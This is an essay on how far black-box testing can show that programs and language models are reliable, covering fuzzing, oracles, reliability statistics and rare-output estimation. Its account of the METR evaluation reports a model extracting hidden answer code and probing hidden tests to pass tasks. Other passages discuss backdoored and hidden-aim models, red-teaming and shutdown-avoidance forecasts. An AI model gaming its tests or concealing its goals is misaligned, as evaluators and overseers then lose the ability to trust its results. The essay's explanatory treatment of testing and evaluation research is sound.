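Most people can't look inside a network, so they have to test it as a black box and infer from the inputs they have tried how it will respond to the rest. In the 1950s mathematicians began to work out how much people can learn from such tests.

### Turing's sixteen-figure numbers

Some critics thought that people could not be machines, because no set of rules governs everything a person does. Turing replied that observation could never establish that no such rules exist, since nobody is ever in a position to say "We have searched enough." His example was his small program on the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another. The program followed rules, but he didn't believe that an observer could find them from the replies, even in a thousand years.

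The arithmetic supports his claim. There are 10^16 sixteen-figure numbers, counting those that begin with zeros. At two seconds a reply, an observer would collect about 16 billion replies in a thousand years, fewer than two for every million possible inputs. Testing every input would take about 630 million years.

The observer does have enough information, though. If Turing's 1,000 units of storage were binary digits, as they are elsewhere in his paper, they could hold at most about 10^301 different programs. A sixteen-figure reply is worth about 53 binary digits, so about twenty replies contain as many binary digits as the program. In principle, an observer could list every program that fits into the space, try each one on the same twenty numbers and cross out any that gave a different reply. Very few would probably be left, but nobody could carry out such a long search. Modern ciphers depend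 on the same difficulty. A spy who has a few messages in both plain and encrypted form usually has enough information to identify the key, but no practical way of finding it.

### Moore's experiments

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out a general theory of such experiments in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of states, and a machine's output depends on its current state. When the experimenter presses a button, the machine moves to a new state that depends on the old one and on the button. The experimenter can press buttons and write down outputs but can't look inside the machine.

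His second theorem is that, for any machine and any experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but that a different experiment could tell apart from the first. An experimenter who doesn't know how many states the machine has therefore can't identify it for certain, even with several identical copies to work with. If the longest run in the experiment was 1,000 presses, the other machine could use extra states to count them, behave like the first for all 1,000, and do something else on the next. A longer experiment would rule out that machine, but not one that counts further.

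If an experimenter knows that the machine has at most n states, and the buttons and outputs are fixed, there are only finitely many machines it could be. Moore also showed that if any sequence of presses can tell two of these machines apart, one with fewer than 2n presses can. The experimenter can therefore keep choosing sequences on which the remaining candidates differ, and eliminate candidates until only one kind of behaviour is left. For this to work on a single copy, the machine must be able to get from any of its states to any other. Otherwise one press might send it into a group of states it can never leave, and the experimenter could not test the others.

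Moore used a combination lock to show how long testing can take. The lock has n states in a row and opens when it reaches the last. In each state, one of m buttons moves it forward and all the others send it back to the start. The combination is n − 1 presses long, so there are m^(n−1) different locks. With 10 buttons and 7 states, that is 10^6, or a million, and each additional state multiplies the number of locks by ten. All the locks look the same until someone enters the right six presses. Each press can complete only one six-press sequence, so an unlucky experimenter will need more than a million presses.

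A test of only six presses can identify the lock, but the outputs don't help the experimenter find the right sequence, because five correct digits produce the same result as none.

Real computers have far too many states for Moore's method. A phone with eight gigabytes of memory has 2 to the power of about 69 billion possible states. Somebody may also have deliberately put a backdoor into a program, meaning hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can build a backdoor into a neural network. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, a tester who can only try inputs has almost no chance of finding, in any reasonable time, an input that triggers the backdoor.

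### The presence and absence of bugs

Dijkstra said in his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer* that programmers can find many bugs by testing, but that testing is "hopelessly inadequate" for proving that a program has none. A single wrong answer refutes the claim that a program is always right, but without further assumptions, a correct answer shows only that the program was right for that input.

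Trying every input is rarely possible. A program that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 10^22 years. A program that takes a single 32-bit number has only 4.3 billion inputs, and a computer can go through those in seconds or minutes. But most programs also store information from earlier inputs, so the tester has to consider sequences of inputs as well as single ones.

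Dijkstra's sentence comes from an argument for proving programs correct. He thought programmers should develop a program and its proof together, and write only programs simple enough for this. He suggested that, well before the end of the 1970s, they might build systems "virtually free of bugs" with a few per cent of the labour then needed. This was much too optimistic. Even in 2009, the proof of the seL4 kernel took about nine times as much work as the kernel itself.

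Dijkstra also called proof the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly, which goes too far. A program that fails on one input in ten would be very unlikely to pass fifty randomly chosen tests. He was right that testing only some inputs can't provide certainty, but most people who test software are trying to reduce their doubts, and for that they need some reason to think that the inputs they tried resemble the ones they didn't.

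### What lets a few tests stand in for many

The computer scientist Gilles Bernot argues in *Testing Against Formal Specifications* that a set of tests can be judged only together with an oracle and a list of hypotheses about the program. The tests are adequate if, given those hypotheses, the program passes all of them exactly when it is correct. Stronger hypotheses reduce the number of tests needed, from every input when the tester assumes almost nothing to none when the tester assumes the program is correct.

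If the hypotheses are false, passing the tests proves nothing. Bernot points out that even proofs depend on hypotheses. He writes that more than half of the "proved" programs for computing the factorial of n (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) accept negative numbers and then loop for ever. Minsky's program does the same when given −2.

Testers most often assume that a program treats all the inputs in a group alike, so that one member can represent the rest. For a square-root program, they might try one large number, one small number, zero and one negative number. This works if the groups match the way the program behaves. Minsky's program runs the same lines for 2 and 0.0001, but its value for R is right for 2 and more than three times too large for 0.0001. A tester who checked only that every line ran correctly on some positive number would have missed this error.

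Another assumption is that a fault will show up in small cases. It usually does, but Java's standard method for searching a sorted list was a well-known exception. The method finds the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the item, and repeats. It located the middle by adding the positions of the first and last remaining entries and halving the sum. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the code, announced that it had contained a bug for about nine years. On lists of more than about a billion entries, the sum could be too large for a 32-bit number and come out negative, which made the search fail.

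Engineers can also often rely on nearby cases giving similar results. If a bridge holds ten tonnes, it will almost certainly hold nine. They can't generally rely on this with programs, because changing one digit can send a program down a completely different path, as in Moore's lock. Neural networks use smoother arithmetic, but an image classifier can still change its label after an alteration too small for a person to see.

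A test result also carries over to later runs only if nothing important has changed inside the machine. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery counted time in tenths of a second, and each count was off by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to a third of a second, enough to make the battery search the wrong part of the sky for the missile. Its designers had expected it to run for only a few hours at a time, and a short test would have shown almost no error.

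De Millo, Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed a way to check tests in 1978, a year before De Millo and Lipton attacked program proofs. They assumed that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, so most faults are small slips. A tester can then introduce small slips on purpose and see whether the tests catch them. For example, changing the tolerance in Minsky's program from 0.001 to 0.01 makes it stop one pass earlier for an input of 2, with R at 1.4167 instead of 1.4142. A test that accepts any R within 0.01 of the root still passes, so it is too loose to detect the change. The assumption doesn't help with a fault that somebody has hidden deliberately, and it is hard to apply to a neural network, where no programmer chose the weights.

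Tests alone can't establish any of these assumptions. Testers who can read the code may be able to check whether a program keeps a clock or adds large numbers. With a trained network, they usually have to guess which inputs it treats alike.

### The oracle problem

Bernot's formula also requires an oracle to judge each answer. Cem Kaner, a specialist in software testing, recalls in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that he first learned to think of a test as a comparison with a known result, but testers often have no known result to use.

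Elaine Weyuker discussed programs whose output is hard to check in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). People write some programs, such as weather simulations, because they don't know the answer. Others produce too much output for anyone to check it all. A tester may also rely on an oracle (a means of judging whether output is correct) that seems reliable but is wrong, because the tester has misunderstood what the program is for. Weyuker suggested comparing the program's output with that of a second, independently written program, as the Csmith researchers later did with compilers. She also noted that people can often tell that an answer is absurd without knowing the right one. For example, a bill for minus £40 million is clearly wrong, even to someone who hasn't added it up.

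The problem has become more serious with AI models that can write and run programs, partly because a model may satisfy the oracle without doing the task. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, ran into this in June when it tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this figure is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can keep running.

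METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

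| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

A made-up example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model solves three out of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the examiner leaves out the four tasks where it cheated. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's horizon under the first rule, shorter under the second and equal to it under the third.

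Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was probably not far ahead of others.

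An oracle can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 programming problems that developers had widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a real repair to one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the code as it was before the repair and a description of the fault, but not the tests. Its solution must pass the tests that accompanied the original repair without breaking older features.

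OpenAI's staff and outside engineers reviewed 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. In one case, the original repair had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

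OpenAI chose these 138 problems because they were difficult for a model, so they are not a random sample. The faulty ones make up about 16% of the full set of 500. The other 362 may also have faults, including tests that are too lenient, which wouldn't show up as failures. AI developers have an interest in blaming a test when their models stop improving on it, but anyone can check the two public examples. Three experts had independently reviewed every candidate problem in 2024 to remove faults of this kind, so the audit also shows how hard they are to spot.

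OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because of a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, which is easy to miss because no test fails. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while AI agents examining the same tasks named it in only 4.1%.

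### Looking for behaviour nobody predicted

Testers who choose inputs themselves tend to choose ones they have thought about. One way to avoid this is to choose inputs at random. In 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working from home over a telephone line during a storm, and noise on the line kept adding stray characters to what he typed. He was surprised that this made standard programs crash. With Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So, he then fed streams of random characters to almost 90 programs on seven versions of the Unix operating system. They reported in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990) that between a quarter and a third of the programs on each version crashed or hung.

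This method, now called fuzzing, avoids most of the oracle problem because hardly any program is supposed to crash or hang. But because it checks only for crashes and hangs, it misses wrong answers. Purely random inputs are also unlikely to reach code that runs only for specific values. If part of a program runs only when the input is one particular 32-bit number, a random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of reaching it.

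Later fuzzers reach more of a program by recording which parts of the code each input runs. They keep any input that reaches new code and make further changes to it. Suppose a program checks a six-digit combination one digit at a time. A black-box tester may need a million attempts, but a tester who can see the program move on after each correct digit needs at most 60, ten for each digit. Michał Zalewski, who wrote a widely used fuzzer of this kind, ran it on an image-reading program in 2014, starting with a file that contained only the word "hello". The fuzzer eventually produced valid JPEG images, although it had no information about the format to begin with.

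Even when nobody knows the right answer to either of two questions, a tester may know how the answers should be related. In 1998, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed using such relations to check programs, an approach called metamorphic testing. For example, multiplying a number by 100 should multiply its square root by 10. The textbook's version of the square-root program returns 0.0323 for 0.0001 and 0.1003 for 0.01. The second answer is only about three times the first, so the tester can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing either root. But an incorrect program can also satisfy the relation. A program that always returned twice the true root would pass.

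Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun used the method on Apollo, Baidu's software for self-driving cars, in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019). They took laser scans of real streets and added random points outside the area the software was supposed to consider. These points should not have made any obstacle inside that area disappear, so Zhou and Sun could look for errors without knowing how many obstacles there really were. In about 3% of the scans, adding ten points made the software miss an obstacle it had previously detected. Adding 1,000 points did so in about a third.

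For language models, the usual way to look for unexpected behaviour has been to ask people to provoke it. This is called red-teaming, after the military practice of having a team play the enemy. In a 2022 study by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, about 300 paid workers made nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful answers from language models. People can follow up a promising reply and invent tricks that no random process would find. But about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the results depended heavily on what a small group thought to try. Reviewers also often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded.

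Also in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write 500,000 questions for another. A third program, trained to recognise offensive language, flagged more than 18,000 of the replies, or about 3.7%. This produced far more questions than a team of people could, but the researchers relied on the third program to judge the replies, and it could make mistakes.

### Automated audits

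By 2025 researchers were using language models to carry out whole investigations of other models. Researchers give the auditing model a suspicion to investigate, and it talks to the other model over many turns, changing its approach based on the replies. It may play a user or make up the results of the other model's actions, such as the contents of a company's email. Another model then reads the conversations and scores them.

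Anthropic released a tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025 and tried it on 14 models. In some of the invented situations, a model working inside a company came across apparent wrongdoing and could report it. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as a company putting clean water into the sea. A person writing a list of tests would probably not have included that case. But whether a report is justified is a matter of judgement, and the oracle here was another language model.

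The audit in which OpenAI looked for memorised answers had a much better oracle. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible, because the tests required things the descriptions didn't mention. One problem required a setting named "edit_only". The model's written reasoning mentioned that the setting had been added to the software at about that time, which suggested that its training data included the project's release notes. OpenAI then wanted to know how widespread this was.

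For each problem in the set, OpenAI gave an older model, GPT-5, the description, the original repair and the tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw out what another model had memorised about the problem, and it did this with GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could vary its instructions and questions, and could write the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judging model assessed how much new information about the problem had come out. GPT-5 had the answers and might have leaked them in its questions, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for this. People then reviewed the published examples.

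All three models had memorised some of the material. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini described a fault that let usernames end with an invisible line break, and reproduced the repair and its line numbers. Claude recalled four lines that programmers had removed from an astronomy package, and quoted the comment above them word for word. GPT-5.2's example is less conclusive. Given a hint about a missing username, it produced a repair that also checked for a missing password, as the original had, but a sensible programmer might have thought of that independently.

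These results show that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but not how many. If GPT-5 failed to draw the answer from a model in 15 turns, a different question might still have done so. Dijkstra's point applies here even though OpenAI was in a much stronger position than most auditors, because it knew what it was looking for and could compare each reply with the original repair.

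Researchers can plant something in a model to find out how much auditors miss when they don't know what they are looking for. In early 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim. The aim was to score highly on the scoring systems used in training, even by doing things users wouldn't want, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Three of four teams of researchers worked out the aim. Later that year, Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent with tools for examining the model's internals. The agent succeeded in about 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations.

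The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages. One failure is weak evidence about black-box testing in general, but the successful teams had relied heavily on material the fourth couldn't see.

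## How much confidence a run of passed tests gives

Even when testers find no failures, they can work out how often a program might still fail. Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet led to a serious complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that after n operations without a complication, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, a formula statisticians call the rule of three.

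### The rule of three

If a program fails on a fraction p of its inputs, a randomly chosen test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises. By convention, statisticians rule out any p for which it is below 5%, so the highest failure rate not ruled out is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so this limit is about 3/n. Eypasch's team recommends the formula for n above 30. At n = 30 it gives 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

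After 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people use the program ten million times a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million clean trials, the number of uses in three days.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit. If the program really failed 0.03% of the time, about one in every 20 runs of 10,000 tests would have no failures, just by luck. The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it, since the program might never fail. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits as cautious estimates may lead to bad decisions later. For example, a surgeon who has done a new operation 30 times without a death might put its risk at 10% and go back to an older operation with a known risk of 5%.

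The derivation assumes that the tests are independent, that the oracle is reliable, and that the testers draw their inputs from the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

If the oracle detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Dependence between tests can weaken the evidence far more. A tester who asks a chatbot the same question 10,000 times, with its random choices switched off, has in effect run one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a cautious assessor who doubts that the tests are independent may eventually lose confidence as the passes accumulate. This is because a very long run of passes is what one would expect if all the tests were bound to have the same result and the first happened to pass.

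If the test inputs don't match a user's operational profile, the limit can be meaningless for that user. Suppose a square-root program fails only on very small numbers, and one test input in 100,000 is that small. 10,000 tests will probably all pass, and the tester will then correctly report a failure rate below 0.03% for that mix of inputs. A physicist who enters a very small number one time in ten will see the program fail 10% of the time, more than 300 times the reported limit.

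### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known requirement for very reliable equipment comes from civil aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

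By the rule of three, showing this by testing one copy of a program would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers several ways to reduce the time and finds none adequate. It sets a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

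Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can still leave an impractically long wait. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed its bugs. They calculated that if the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair takes longer to reach and lowers the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

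Running the tests faster than real time helps with some systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrinks to 16 months. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then calculate this low rate from each version's own failure rate, which is high enough to measure. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some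 inputs are difficult for everybody.

A team can't establish whether the versions fail independently by watching for joint failures, because these would be too rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. The team could test for a century and probably see no joint failure. If it then assumed independence, it would overrate the system's reliability more than 300-fold. To rule out such an error by testing, the team would have to test the whole system for as long as before.

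### What other evidence can add

People know something about a new flight-control system before they test it. Its makers have experience, follow strict procedures, and may have proved parts of the program correct. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much this should count using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it in light of the evidence.

If an observer has no idea how reliable a program is and treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after t₀ hours without a failure the observer should put the probability of the program surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000, and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion.

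A similar calculation works for software that acts only on demand, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses 4,602 successful demands as an example. If all failure rates were considered equally likely before testing, the chance of a failure after this record is about 1% in the next 46 demands, 10% in the next 500 and 18% in the next 1,000. The amount of testing needed depends on the starting beliefs. After a failed test, engineers can repair the fault and restart the count from zero. The paper cites Littlewood and Wright's finding that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing.

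Strong prior beliefs give better figures, but the figures then come mostly from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours gives it a 50% chance of running for a million. The observer had to start by giving it a 46% chance, so the 1,000 hours of testing added four percentage points.

The makers' record of past successes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a company has used a method n times and succeeded every time, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which is too low for an airliner. The estimate is valid only if the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

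Evidence that a program has no faults is more powerful, because a program without faults never fails. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes treating good design and thorough checking as evidence of this kind. If a program has a 90% chance of being fault-free, it has at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of demands. According to the work on correlated tests, an assessor who gives some weight to the program being fault-free can also no longer lose confidence merely because it passes more tests.

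Passed tests can strengthen the case that a program has no fault, but only against faults that would probably have shown up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the program has a fault that would make it fail on one demand in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that the fault exists drops to about 0.6%. If the fault would cause a failure on only one demand in a million, the same tests leave the chance at almost 10%. Somebody also has to justify the initial 90% confidence that the fault is absent. A machine-checked proof might justify it for a small program such as seL4, but for most large programs the figure would be a guess.

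In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims about complex software, but still well short of a claim that it fails only once in a billion hours. The aviation guidelines of the time avoided the problem by setting no numerical target for software errors and recommending good practice instead. Under Britain's nuclear guidelines, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so that a plant's safety would not depend on greater reliability than that. More recently, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has highly recommended statistical testing for its most demanding category, while noting that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

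Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after almost 20 years. They complained that people had credited them with setting a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone could demonstrate. They wrote that the limit depends on the system, and that a reactor protection program of a few lines is very different from air traffic control. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the simulator and the oracle were right. They also reported that some engineers they respected wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between two ways of certifying software means judging which would lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability.

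### Rare answers from language models

The argument from possible perfection is of little use for language models. A model assigns every possible next word some probability, so almost any answer could appear unless the surrounding software removes the least likely words. Developers therefore can't plausibly claim that the chance of a harmful answer is zero. They have to find out how small it is, because people send popular models billions of queries a day and even a very small chance could produce many harmful answers.

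In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it takes only one answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models whose developers had trained them to be safe. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it instead chose words at random, as models usually do, and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figure for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

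Testers can use this randomness by measuring the probability that the model gives an unsafe answer to a query. That probability shows how close the model came to failing, whereas a single safe answer shows only that it passed. The distribution of near-failures may also indicate what will happen with more queries.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this idea. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. The method has four steps:

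1. Measure p for each query in a test set, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises as p rises, and spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Rank the queries. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top thousandth of all such queries, and the tenth highest marks the top hundredth.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, in the form ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
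4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set the share to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores follow the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line.

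In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of p by the same proportion. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. At 10,000 queries it should be about 2.67, and at 100,000 about 1.78, so the worst query would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A tester who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would very probably not have seen the behaviour at all.

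The same line gives the chance that the behaviour appears at least once when every query gets one answer. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If p is one in a million for each of 500,000 queries, the chance of at least one bad answer is 39%.

The researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model's software can calculate directly.

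Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the worst 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

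The researchers also ran a more realistic but smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a key word. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. In another experiment, they gave a model different instructions about its role and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 when no instruction in the test sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

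A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries were sampled. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three powers of ten, because checking the right answer for a billion queries was impractical. They argue that forecasting further requires extending the same line only a little. They may be right, but the line can't account for a new kind of query, just as a flood record is a poor guide if a dam has been built upstream.

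### Sampling from an unsafe variant

Relying on a fixed sentence weakens most of these experiments, because a model could give the same instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer to a query. They build a variant of the model that often gives harmful answers, sample from it, and correct for the difference between the two models.

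The correction gives each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. Harmless answers count as zero. The estimate is the total divided by the number of samples:

estimated risk = (1/k) × sum of [P(original) ÷ P(variant)] over the harmful answers among k samples

Suppose, for simplicity, that only one harmful answer is possible. The original model gives it once in 10,000 times and the variant gives it half the time. In 1,000 samples from the variant, it appears about 500 times, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's rate. A tester who took 1,000 samples from the original instead would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

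To make the variant, the researchers record a model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. An answer's weight is a product over all its words, so they can't make the variant as unsafe as possible. A 5% disagreement on each of 200 words, always in the same direction, would multiply to a factor of about 17,000, and a few answers with extreme weights would dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blend the variant's word probabilities with the original's, and return to the original model after the first part of the answer. The two sets of probabilities are identical from then on, so the weight stops changing. An automatic search over a tenth of the queries picks the best settings.

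The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough for risks of around one in 10,000. Estimates of rarer risks are harder to verify. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 direct samples are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison left out queries for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. One of the published estimates is five in a trillion, which direct sampling could not confirm.

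Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had less than one chance in a million of answering harmfully when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. The model that wrote the rewordings was asked only to paraphrase, not to defeat the safety training. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when the next person words the request differently.

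Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly all of the rest were versions of questions that also appeared in the 30%. Predicting the risk of new questions would be harder.

### Estimating a tail through queries alone

Outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's weights or word probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's replies. RareTrap draws a short list of random numbers and turns it into a prompt using a second, openly available model's numerical representation of words. The same numbers always produce the same prompt, so every prompt has a definite probability. The tested model always chooses its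 most probable next word, so the prompts are the only source of chance.

RareTrap then approaches the rare behaviour in stages, using a method engineers developed to estimate the risk of structural failure. Suppose the behaviour is an extremely long reply. The tester sends 100 random prompts and keeps the ten that produce the longest replies. The software makes small random changes to the numbers behind those ten, and keeps a change only if the reply stays above the length that all ten had reached. This produces 100 prompts from the top tenth of the distribution. The tester again keeps the best ten and repeats the process.

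If three such stages each keep a tenth of the prompts, and 20 of the final 100 prompts produce replies past the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or about one in 5,000 random prompts. Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 queries. They tested ten open models for very long replies and for repetitive ones, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for very long replies only. They were able to provoke the behaviour they tested for in every model.

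The staged approach works because replies can be a little longer or a little more repetitive, so it can progress in small steps, like a fuzzer that finds a combination one digit at a time. If the behaviour could only be present or absent, the early stages would have no partial progress to build on.

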